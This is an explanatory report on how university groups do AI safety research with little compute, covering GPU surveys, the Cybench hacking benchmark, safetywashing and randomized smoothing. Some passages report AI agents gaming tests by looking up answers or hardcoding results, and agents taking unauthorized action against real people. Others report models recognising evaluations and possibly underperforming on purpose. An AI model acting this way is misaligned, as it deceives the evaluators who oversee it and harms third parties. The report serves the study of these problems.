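# Academic AI safety research under severe compute and funding constraints

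## What university groups have to work with

AI safety research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and of how to detect and limit the harm when they don't. Much of it happens inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nonprofits and government institutes do some, and so do university groups (research teams led from a university, whoever funds them). University groups have less money, fewer engineers and far less compute, the computing power used to train, run or study AI models.

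In one week of 2024, Princeton University announced that it would buy 300 H100s, then Nvidia's best graphics processing units (GPUs) for AI, and Meta announced that it would buy 350,000. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao et al., 2024), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), puts the general ratio between companies and universities at more than 1,000 to 1. Princeton's order still placed it among the best-equipped universities in the world, along with Harvard, which had bought 384 H100s, and the University of Texas at Austin, which planned to buy 600.

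The thousandfold figure is rough. Companies use many of their chips to serve customers, so no safety researcher at Meta had 350,000 GPUs to work with, and most universities own far fewer than 300 H100s. The figure is also two years old. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of data on the field, the world's stock of AI chips grew from the equivalent of about 6.9 million H100s at the end of 2024 to 17.1 million a year later. To keep its share, a university had to expand its cluster to about two and a half times its size that year.

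Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, or $62.5 million a year (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*). That offer was extreme, but it exceeded the total yearly research spending of an American PhD-granting computing department at the 90th percentile, which *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) puts at $45.5 million. Klyman and colleagues give a broader ratio of 225 to 1, between the $340 billion that the AI industry invested in 2021 and the $1.5 billion that US agencies gave to academic AI research. That ratio overstates industry's advantage because it compares a world total with one country's public spending.

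### Weights, access and GPU-hours

Whether a few GPUs are enough depends on what a group wants to do with a model. A language model consists of a program and a very long list of learned numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it behaves. People measure a model's size by its number of parameters. The program uses the weights to predict the next token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word.

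Training sets the weights. The computer runs text through the model, measures how wrong each prediction was, works backward to find how much each weight contributed to the error, adjusts all the weights slightly and repeats. The first and longest phase, pre-training, uses huge general-purpose datasets. Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights and applies the same procedure to a much smaller set of chosen examples. Alignment training, which makes a model behave as its developers or users intend, usually happens at this stage. Running a model, called inference, needs only the forward pass, the step that runs text through the model, and doesn't change the weights.

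By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and running it takes about two. Pre-training on 300 billion tokens therefore takes about 900,000 times as much compute as running the same model over one million tokens. Fine-tuning on that million tokens takes only three times as much compute as running the model over them, so the high compute needs of pre-training come almost entirely from the amount of text.

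Memory is a separate limit, and a machine that can easily run a model may not have enough to train it. A model with seven billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card. Ordinary training also requires storing the gradients and their running averages, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 gigabytes. That is more than a single H100 can hold.

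Universities usually ration compute in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, so four GPUs running for 18 days use 1,728 GPU-hours. The unit does not account for the large differences between chips.

University groups need access to models as well as compute. Anyone may download, inspect and modify the weights of an open-weight model. With API access, a researcher sends inputs over the network and receives outputs, while the company keeps the weights and does the computing, normally for a fee. That is enough to test how a model answers, but not to examine the computations that produced the answer. Of the 95 notable models of 2025 that Stanford HAI classified by type of access, developers offered 45 through an API, and they withheld the training code for 80 of the 95, which a larger university cluster would not have changed.

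### Four GPUs for a few days

The most detailed evidence on what compute individual academics can use comes from a survey in *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), by a team at Brown University. The team circulated the survey for three weeks in April 2024 by word of mouth, on Twitter and in Slack channels shared by several universities. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions answered, about 60% of them PhD students. People who feel short of GPUs may well have been more likely to reply, and fifty volunteers are too few to give precise percentages for a whole profession. But the survey asked what each person could use for one project and for how long, which is more informative about an individual researcher's access than a total for a whole campus.

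The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Respondents with more resources could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. The common GPUs were the RTX 3090, a desktop card with 24 gigabytes of memory that cost $1,300; the A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes that cost $4,800; and the A100, a data-center chip with 80 gigabytes that cost $19,000. An A100 does more than four times as many operations per second as an RTX 3090. Only 10% of respondents had any access to H100s, then the newest generation.

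Most of the respondents (85%) had no cloud budget, though renting from a cloud provider is the standard advice for anyone short of hardware. Price explains much of this. Khandelwal and colleagues put the cost of owning a machine with eight A100s at under $200,000, against about $650,000 to reserve a similar one from Amazon for five years. Owning is much cheaper if the machine stays busy. But a group that owns four GPUs and can't rent more has no way to use 64 for a week when an experiment needs them.

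Two-thirds of respondents rated their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. One described waiting two to three days for a GPU, and others complained that queues grew before conference deadlines. For 41%, the cluster could not run one job across several machines, which limits the size of model they can handle no matter how many GPUs the university owns. Conditions varied widely. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer and no cluster, while a Swiss respondent was looking forward to a national pool of 10,000 H100s.

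Between 70% and 80% of respondents used their GPUs for fine-tuning, for running models and for training small ones, and 57% for analyzing models. Only 17% did any pre-training, all of it on models below one billion parameters. Much safety research doesn't require pre-training, because it involves testing, modifying or analyzing models that someone else has already trained. The constraint matters most for questions about pre-training itself, such as whether removing dangerous material from the training text makes a model safer. Answering that properly requires training at least two models from scratch.

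### Buying hardware or waiting

Khandelwal and colleagues suspected that academics were giving up on pre-training too early, partly because nobody knew how long it would take on their machines. To find out, they took nine language and vision models with between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters and kept each model's published training recipe. They timed a few training steps on one, two, four and eight GPUs of each type, then used those timings to estimate how long the full run would take. The study took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

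They also searched for the fastest software settings. Some settings, such as compiling the code for the specific chip, improved speed with no trade-off. Others saved memory but would normally slow training, for instance by discarding intermediate results and computing them again later. In some cases these still cut total training time by as much as 71%, because the memory they freed let the GPU process more examples at once.

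Pythia-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs, or 192 GPU-days. Four A100s would need 41 days with default settings but need only 18 with the best settings. That is 72 GPU-days, which is within reach of the better-equipped respondents. The table gives the model's training time on different machines and the machines' 2024 prices. The price of the eight-card RTX 3090 machine is the sum of the part prices that Khandelwal and colleagues list.

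| Machine | Approximate price | Days to train Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 RTX 3090s | $4,000 | 109 |
| 8 RTX 3090s | $21,000 | 30 |
| 2 H100s | $60,000 | 16 |
| 4 A100s | $85,000 | 18 |
| 4 H100s | $130,000 | 8 |
| 8 A100s | $160,000 | 9 |
| 8 H100s | $250,000 | 4 |

A lab can spend more than $100,000 and wait about a week, or spend $4,000 and wait more than 100 days. But four H100s are both cheaper and faster than eight A100s, as are two H100s compared with four A100s.

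Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that one training run costs $800 on the eight A100s and $600 on H100s, with the purchase price spread over five years. By the same calculation, a run on the two RTX 3090s costs roughly $240, so the cheapest machine is also the cheapest per run, counting hardware alone. But it can complete only about 17 runs in five years, compared with some 450 on eight H100s, so a PhD student who finds a mistake after the first run has lost a semester.

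Careful engineering lets a university group train models large enough for useful scientific experiments, but far smaller than the systems whose safety people worry about most. Training Pythia-6.9B takes 170 days on four A100s and 1,769 days, nearly five years, on four RTX 3090s. Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, has about three trillion parameters by Stanford HAI's figures, more than 400 times as many as Pythia-6.9B.

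### How companies took over large-scale training

Universities once trained most large models. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable models and called a model large-scale if it ranked in the top quarter for compute among models of its time. Academic labs made about 65% of these large-scale models in the early 2010s, but only about 10% by the early 2020s. In 2022, teams from industry alone made around 81%, and academic institutions alone produced one of that year's 23 models with over a billion parameters.

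The same authors looked at the hardware that researchers reported in 2,333 papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. Teams with industry authors used hardware five times as powerful as other teams did. This can be consistent with the thousandfold gap, which compares the total holdings of large companies and universities in 2024 rather than the equipment behind a typical published paper in 2021. For much everyday research, the smaller ratio was the relevant one, at least before the spending boom that followed ChatGPT.

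Besiroglu and colleagues worried that as the important models come to require compute and engineering that only companies have, academics will shift to topics that cost less to study, leaving fewer people without a commercial stake to examine those models. Their publication data are consistent with the shift in topics. Across 25 subfields of machine learning, the more often abstracts mentioned terms such as "GPU" or "large-scale," the smaller the share of papers from purely academic teams. This keyword-based correlation can't establish that a lack of compute drove the academics out. Besiroglu and colleagues note that academics also have broader interests and may find less to learn in a heavily explored area.

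Academics could scrutinize BERT without being able to train it, because Google released the language model with its weights in 2018. The number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT or its relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. Closed weights are therefore at least as much of a danger to outside scrutiny as small computing clusters, and companies decide which of their models outsiders may examine closely.

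AI companies are sharing less of their technical work. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) complains that Google DeepMind has stopped publishing technical details of its leading models and holds back some papers for six months. HAI's directors, who wrote the piece, run a university institute and want more support for university research, so they are not neutral. But the AI Index data on training code also suggest that companies are sharing less.

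More recent counts show universities producing few notable models on their own. Epoch AI, a research organization, lists models as notable for advancing the state of the art, for historical importance or for citations. For 2023, Klyman and colleagues reported 51 from industry and 15 from academia. For 2024, Allen and Taufer write, Epoch AI identified none from academia. For 2025, the list had 87 from industry, five from collaborations between industry and academia, and one from academia alone. Epoch AI keeps adding older models, so the counts change slightly between editions; the 2025 figures date from February 2026.

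Academia produced 68.1% of the 2024 AI publications whose authors' sector is known, and industry produced 11.5%. Companies alone accounted for 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six in 2024, a drop that may partly reflect companies publishing less. Universities therefore look dominant in AI when institutions are ranked by papers, though they nearly disappear when ranked by the models they train.

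Allen and Taufer, writing in November 2026, add that the gap between universities is widening. Over the latest year, research spending at the 90th percentile of computing departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million, while spending in the bottom quarter barely changed. The National Science Foundation, the main US funder of academic computing research, kept its total funding steady in fiscal 2025 but made about 20% fewer new grants, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. National computing allocations and dedicated safety grants help some groups. For hardware, Allen and Taufer still rely on the 2024 survey of academics that produced the figures of four GPUs and 85% without a cloud budget, and apparently nobody has published a better count since.

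### Losing people

Higher salaries and better access to GPUs both draw researchers from universities to industry. Klyman and colleagues put the average pay of an American computer science professor at $113,000 and that of an AI research scientist at a company such as Meta at $335,000.

The result is clearest among new PhDs. In 2011 they were equally likely to go into academia or industry. By 2022, according to *AI in Academia*, a blog post on the AI Index data, 77% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry. The share then fell to 62.75% in 2024. The education chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes industry's share as flat, which fits these figures only if "share" there means the number of people. The total number of new PhDs rose 22% over those two years, so for every 100 in 2022 there were 122 in 2024, and 62.75% of 122 is about 77. Companies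 hired about as many new PhDs as before and all the growth went to academia, so the drain is still large but, for now, no longer getting worse.

Established researchers publish less after they leave academia. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* reports that AI researchers who leave for good write 65% fewer papers a year afterward and earn 63% more than comparable people who change jobs within academia. Someone who joins a company's safety team may do more safety work than before, with better tools, but outsiders see less of it and graduate students lose a supervisor. Part-time appointments used to reduce the loss by letting professors work for a company and keep teaching. Professors who spoke to Fortune for *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) disagreed about whether these appointments have become rarer.

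Training a large model also takes dedicated engineers, whom universities have never had, to split the job across hundreds of GPUs and repair it when hardware fails. Besiroglu and colleagues point out that PhD students mostly work alone or in small teams. A grant that pays only for GPUs does not fix this shortage of engineers.

### Public goods and fair shares

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A published method for making models safer fits this description well, since any company can adopt it without using it up. Public goods invite free-riding, which means benefiting without contributing. A burden-sharing comparison tries to detect free-riding by comparing what each actor contributes with what it could contribute. Raw totals favor rich actors, while totals relative to resources can favor poor ones, so the result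 depends heavily on what is counted. The question here is whether university groups, which have so little, do more of the safety work than they are credited with.

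## Benchmarks: Cybench and the cost of testing agents

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. To build one, a group needs people who know a subject well enough to write good tasks and check the answers. The group only has to run finished models, not train its own, and API access is usually enough for that. Any developer can then run the published tasks on its own models at its own expense. Because a few people's work can serve the whole field this way, benchmarks are attractive to a laboratory with four GPUs.

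*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford University, measures how well language models can break into computer systems. Both criminals and the security professionals who test their clients' defenses by attacking them would like to automate that skill. The benchmark's 40 tasks date from 2022 to 2024 and come from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams race to find a secret string (the flag) hidden in a deliberately insecure system. The competitions were Hack The Box's Cyber Apocalypse, SekaiCTF, GlacierCTF and HKCERT's contest in Hong Kong.

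The competition organizers had already designed the challenges and published them with written solutions. The Stanford team selected tasks across six areas of security, put them into one format and wrote a script for each to prove it was solvable. Twenty of the 27 authors worked on one to eight tasks each, so the project mainly required labor. Open Philanthropy, a foundation, funded it.

### How Cybench scores a model

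A model attempts each task through an agent, a program that carries out the model's commands. The agent sends the model the task description, runs the model's proposed command on an isolated computer, returns the output and repeats the process. Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 steps and one attempt per task. A program then checks whether the model found the flag, so no person has to grade the answer.

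Running a model on Cybench was cheap. Each step allowed at most 6,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, so a model could use no more than 3.6 million input tokens and 1.2 million output tokens on all 40 tasks. At the 2025 prices of Claude Opus 4.1, an expensive Anthropic model, that would cost at most $144.

Cybench (Zhang et al.) measures a challenge's difficulty by its first-solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve it in the original competition. Similar benchmarks had relied on points that organizers assigned before anyone competed. First-solve times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. They give only a rough idea of the human effort behind a score because team sizes differed between competitions.

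The best of the eight models in the 2024 paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved seven of the 40 tasks, or 17.5%. GPT-4o solved five, and the weakest model, Llama 3 70B, solved two. Eleven tasks had first-solve times of 11 minutes or less. Between them, the models solved eight of these and none of the other 29.

When models fail most tasks, a pass-or-fail score shows little about how they differ. Cybench therefore also breaks each task into subtasks, a series of questions that lead up to the flag, and gives partial credit. On one task with five questions, GPT-4o answered four correctly, for a score of 0.8. Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1-preview each solved 10% of the full tasks, but o1-preview averaged 46.8% on the subtasks and Claude 3 Opus 36.8%.

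### Who used it, and for what

The UK's AI Safety Institute and OpenAI already had their own capture-the-flag tests but had not released them, so nobody else could run them. Cybench was public, and within about two months the US government was using it to test an unreleased model.

That model was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested before Anthropic released it in October 2024. The US institute ran Cybench after fixing bugs in some tasks. It gave each model ten attempts per task and up to 100 messages per attempt, or up to 40,000 messages per model, compared with 600 steps in the Stanford experiments. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that the new model succeeded in 26.5% of attempts, the old version in 25.3%, o1-preview in 25.8% and GPT-4o in 19%. The standard errors were between five and seven percentage points, mostly because 40 tasks are a small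 sample, so the test could not rank the top three.

The o1-preview result shows how much a score depends on the setup. The model solved 10% of the tasks in Stanford's tests and later solved more than twice as many with a different agent and far more steps. The hardest task that any model solved had a first-solve time of 75 minutes, up from 11.

The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a judgment on whether the model was safe to release. They wanted to know how much the model added to what people could already do with existing models, and on Cybench it added nothing measurable.

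The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and started using Cybench to compare American and Chinese models. The government's AI Action Plan directs it to publish such comparisons. In CAISI's December 2025 evaluation, the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40%, the same as DeepSeek V3.1, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5%, this time a large enough gap to be meaningful.

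Anthropic's use of Cybench is the best documented among frontier developers. Its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, list Cybench among the cyber evaluations for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) says the company had tracked the benchmark for over a year, and that outside benchmarks help it avoid optimizing for its own tests. The tracker LLM Stats lists a score of 39% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), by other researchers, reuses 35 Cybench tasks in a larger collection.

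None of these users appears to have based a release decision on Cybench alone. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to vetted partners because of its cyber abilities. Cybench results can't explain that choice, because Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released to everyone in February, already had a perfect score.

### From 17.5% to 100%

The table shows Cybench scores for Anthropic's models. The first score comes from Zhang and colleagues, and the next three come from a copy of the Cybench leaderboard on TakeOverBench. The last three come from Hugo Bowne-Anderson's summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. For those three, Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 tasks, citing infrastructure constraints, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

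| Model | Released | Success rate with one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 17.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 100% |

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to measure further improvement. Anthropic considers Cybench saturated. Sources disagree somewhat about the date. According to AI World, Opus 4.6 reached about 100% only with 30 attempts per task, and Mythos Preview was the first model to do so with one. Either way, Cybench stopped distinguishing between the leading models in the first half of 2026, less than two years after its publication. It can still distinguish between weaker models, including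 many that a university group could run on its own hardware.

Some of the later scores may reflect memorized solutions, because the tasks and their solutions are on the public web, where developers collect training text. In 2024 Zhang and colleagues could largely rule this out because nearly all the successful runs were on tasks newer than the model's training data, but that check doesn't work for models trained since. Memorization can't account for the whole rise, though, since Mythos Preview also found thousands of serious flaws in real software, including one in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

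Saturated benchmarks can mislead people who rely on their scores. In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Epoch AI explains that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at first looked about equally capable, partly because scores on many of the benchmarks used to compare them were close to the maximum. But Mythos Preview was much better at developing working attacks.

By May 2026, when CAISI published its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, it had replaced Cybench with a harder test of 285 challenges. Opus 4.6 scored 46% on this test and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, so it can distinguish models that Cybench no longer can. CAISI took the challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University, and the replacement therefore also depends on academic work. Stanford researchers have built BountyBench, which the Stanford AI Lab says tests both attack and defense on 25 real open-source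 systems.

### What it costs to keep testing

Harder tests need longer runs. CAISI allowed a million tokens for each attempt at its 285 challenges, or up to 285 million per model. That total is about 60 times the limit in the original Cybench experiments, but the comparison is approximate because CAISI weights tokens by type.

The most useful public figures on cost come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025), a project led by Princeton University. It tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per run, and averaged about 115,000 tokens each.

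The bill works out to about $4,400 for each of the nine models. A group that repeated the study on one new model a month would spend about $53,000 a year. Matching the US institute's ten attempts per task would take ten times as many runs and cost over half a million dollars a year.

Even the $4,400 average understates the cost of testing the models that matter most to safety, because it includes some very cheap models. Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Princeton team left Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because it expected the test to cost about $20,000, half the cost of the whole study. A lab could buy a machine with eight RTX 3090s for roughly the same amount and use it for years.

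A group can save money by choosing a cheaper test and agent. The cheapest of the nine benchmarks cost $13 per evaluation on average and the most expensive over $450. On the web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and agent cost $171 and another $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Having models reason for longer, which normally costs more, did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Prices also fall, and OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after release. UK AISI has published a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough.

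But limiting attempts to save money can produce the wrong answer. On CyberGym, another academic cyber benchmark, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9% of known vulnerabilities with a limit of $2 per vulnerability. With 30 attempts, at about $45 per task, it reproduced 66.7%. A real attacker would pay $45, so a group that can afford only the $2 test will underestimate the danger.

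Testing agents also takes engineering work. Before the Princeton project, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week, and running it could take several more. Kapoor and colleagues wrote software that spreads the runs over hundreds of rented machines and finishes in hours, and they released it for others to use. Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and Princeton funded the work, and OpenAI donated API credits. Cyber tests also need secure isolation. UK AISI has disclosed that agents in one routine evaluation took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

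A university group can still afford to create a benchmark, but running it on every important new model increasingly requires money from a company, a government or a generous donor. Stanford built Cybench, for example, and Anthropic and CAISI paid for many of the later results.

### The "safetywashing" objection

A cheap, popular benchmark can still be a poor measure of safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues from the Center for AI Safety and several universities argue that many safety benchmarks mostly measure a model's general capability. A developer can then train a bigger model, get a higher "safety" score and advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice they call safetywashing.

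To test the idea, they collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability tests, such as general knowledge and school mathematics, and put them on a common scale. They scored each model's capability as a weighted sum of its 12 results, choosing the weights that made the models' scores differ most. This sum, called the first principal component, captured about 71% of the variation in the results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and used Spearman's correlation to measure how well the two rankings agreed. It is 100% when the rankings match exactly and −100% when one is the reverse of the other.

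The team treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. The table shows selected results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
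| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resisting automated attempts to bypass safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinions back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% |

About half of the benchmarks failed, including GPQA and QuALITY, two question-answering tests that researchers use to study how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Older tests of robustness to altered text also failed, but tests of attempts to bypass a model's safeguards did not.

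The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Suppose one model is right on 60% of questions and always reports 60% confidence, while another is right on 90% and always reports 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, on which lower is better, includes a term equal to accuracy times one minus accuracy. The first model scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the second looks better calibrated when it is only more accurate. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

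Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that designers look for safety properties that don't improve automatically as models do. They also want developers to claim safety progress only when safety has improved more than capability alone would predict. They think it isn't enough to ask people to use a flawed benchmark carefully, because others ignore the instructions. They criticize academics as well as companies, because researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for grants. If this is common, some of the work counted as university safety research is actually capability research.

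### Tests that are meant to track capability

This objection is much weaker against Cybench. Scores on a test of dangerous capabilities are supposed to rise with capability, because the test is meant to warn people when a model can do something harmful. A developer can't easily present a higher score as evidence that a model is safer. Ren and colleagues found that more capable models knew much more that would help someone build weapons or attack computers, and they concluded that such tests are generally not prone to safetywashing.

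Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on Cybench with ten attempts was twice that of a model released about six months earlier. Anthropic's 2025 post presents this as good news for people who defend computer systems, but the same improvement could also help attackers. As a test of capability, Cybench doesn't measure who will use a model or whether the developer's safeguards would prevent misuse.

CAISI's December 2025 figures suggest that general capability doesn't predict cyber capability very well, which is a reason to test it separately. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one of the mathematics tests, 93.1% against 91.8%, but more than 30 points lower on Cybench. Across the seven models in that evaluation, the rank correlation between Cybench and GPQA is only about 20%, and between Cybench and a software engineering test about 55%. Seven models are too few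 for a firm conclusion. Still, a policymaker who had looked only at science and mathematics scores would have overestimated Kimi K2 Thinking's ability to attack computers.

Work since 2025 has raised other doubts about what benchmark scores mean. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the records of their agents' runs and found eight cases in which an agent had looked up the official answer online. Some agents had written plausible results directly into their code to pass the automatic checks. The team discovered only after paying for the runs that one widely available agent came with examples copied from the benchmark, and they had to discard the results. The scoring can also hide important differences, because an agent that gives up and one that leaks the user's credit card number both get zero.

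Developers' choice of benchmarks also affects how capable a model looks. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of them secret, it was closer to a model released eight months earlier. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look bad.

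Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model can often distinguish an evaluation from real use, even when it doesn't mention this in its reasoning. This is a serious problem for tests of honesty or obedience, which a model could pass by behaving well only during the test. Cybench is less vulnerable because a model can't find a flag by pretending, so it could distort its score only by deliberately underperforming.

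## Robustness: guarantees from randomized smoothing

Robustness is a model's ability to keep behaving correctly when its inputs change, whether by chance or through tampering. A benchmark measures a model's performance on inputs that the benchmark's designers chose, but an attacker can choose others. Much robustness research uses image classifiers, which a university group can train on a few GPUs.

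In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made networks misclassify images by changing the pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They searched for the change that increased a network's error the most, and the same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on different images. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), a classifier labels a panda as a gibbon after an unnoticeable change to the photograph. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. They matter most where a wrong answer is dangerous, for instance if a small sticker on a stop sign makes a self-driving car read it as a yield sign.

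### Why experiments were not enough

For years, researchers proposed defenses, tested them against known attacks and published the good results. Other researchers then broke the defenses. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defenses from one leading conference. Seven worked by hiding the gradient, which attackers use to work out how to change the image. The harmful changes still existed, and attackers could find them by other means.

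Researchers responded by testing their defenses with adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defense. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 more published defenses, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. A failed attack shows only that one method didn't work, and a more skillful attacker may still succeed.

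Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, has held up better. But according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it scales poorly to large models and makes them less accurate on ordinary inputs.

A certified defense comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. Early certified defenses worked only on small networks. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues at Columbia University presented the first that could handle ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). They used a technique for protecting databases, which adds enough randomness to a calculation that changing one record barely affects the result. They treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records.

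Bai Li and colleagues then proved a stronger guarantee, but both this guarantee and the earlier one understated how robust the classifiers were. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University found the largest guarantee that the method can give.

### How randomized smoothing works

Randomized smoothing turns any existing classifier, called the base classifier, into a new one with a guarantee:

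1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every color value in each copy. The noise follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of σ.
2. Run the base classifier on every copy and take the most common answer, A, as the final answer.
3. From the votes, calculate a lower bound pA on the probability that the base classifier answers A on a noisy copy, and an upper bound pB on the probability of any other answer.
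4. Calculate the certified radius, R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The final answer stays the same for every change to the image smaller than R. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each color value. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 2.33 for 0.99 and about −2.33 for 0.01.

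Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where color values run from 0 to 1, and the bounds are pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01. Then R = 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. Changing a single color value from 0 to 1 would use up most of R. If an attacker instead changed all of the roughly 150,000 color values in a typical ImageNet picture by the same amount, each could change by only about three-quarters of one brightness level out of 255 before the total change exceeded R.

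The guarantee holds because the noise is much larger than the attacker's change. Noisy copies of the original image form a cloud of points, and noisy copies of the altered image form a second cloud, shifted slightly from the first. The two clouds overlap heavily, so a classifier that labels 99% of the first cloud as A must also label much of the second as A.

Cohen and colleagues found, among all classifiers that would produce the observed votes, the one that would lose the most votes when the cloud shifts. This worst-case classifier divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. With two possible answers and a shift of length d, its share of votes for A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a probability. In the example, a shift of 1 leaves A with about 63% of the vote. At 1.16 the vote is tied, and beyond that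 A could lose.

Real networks are far more complicated than this worst case, but none that produces the same votes can do worse. The proof therefore doesn't depend on the network's internals and applies to a network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the votes alone.

### Cheap to train, expensive to use

The base classifier has to recognize very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on noisy images. For ImageNet this took about three days on four RTX 2080 Ti gaming cards, or roughly 290 GPU-hours. That was within reach of the typical academic in the 2024 survey.

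Certification took much more work per image, at 110 seconds on one card. The team used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the most common answer and another 100,000 to estimate pA, then set pB to 1 − pA. Because the votes are a random sample, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

Larger radii need many more copies. Even if every copy gets the same answer, the largest radius that can be certified at that confidence level is about 1.5σ with 100 copies and about 3.8σ with 100,000. A thousand times as much computation makes the radius about two and a half times as large.

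Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet test images, which works out to about 15 GPU-hours. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 would take over 1,500 GPU-hours, or about five times the compute used for training. A research group can avoid most of this by testing a sample, and because the runs are independent, it can spread them over any idle GPUs. A company that wanted a certificate for every customer's image would have to run the full computation for each one. An answer without a certificate needed only 100 noisy copies of the image and 0.15 seconds, but that still means running the network 100 times instead of once.

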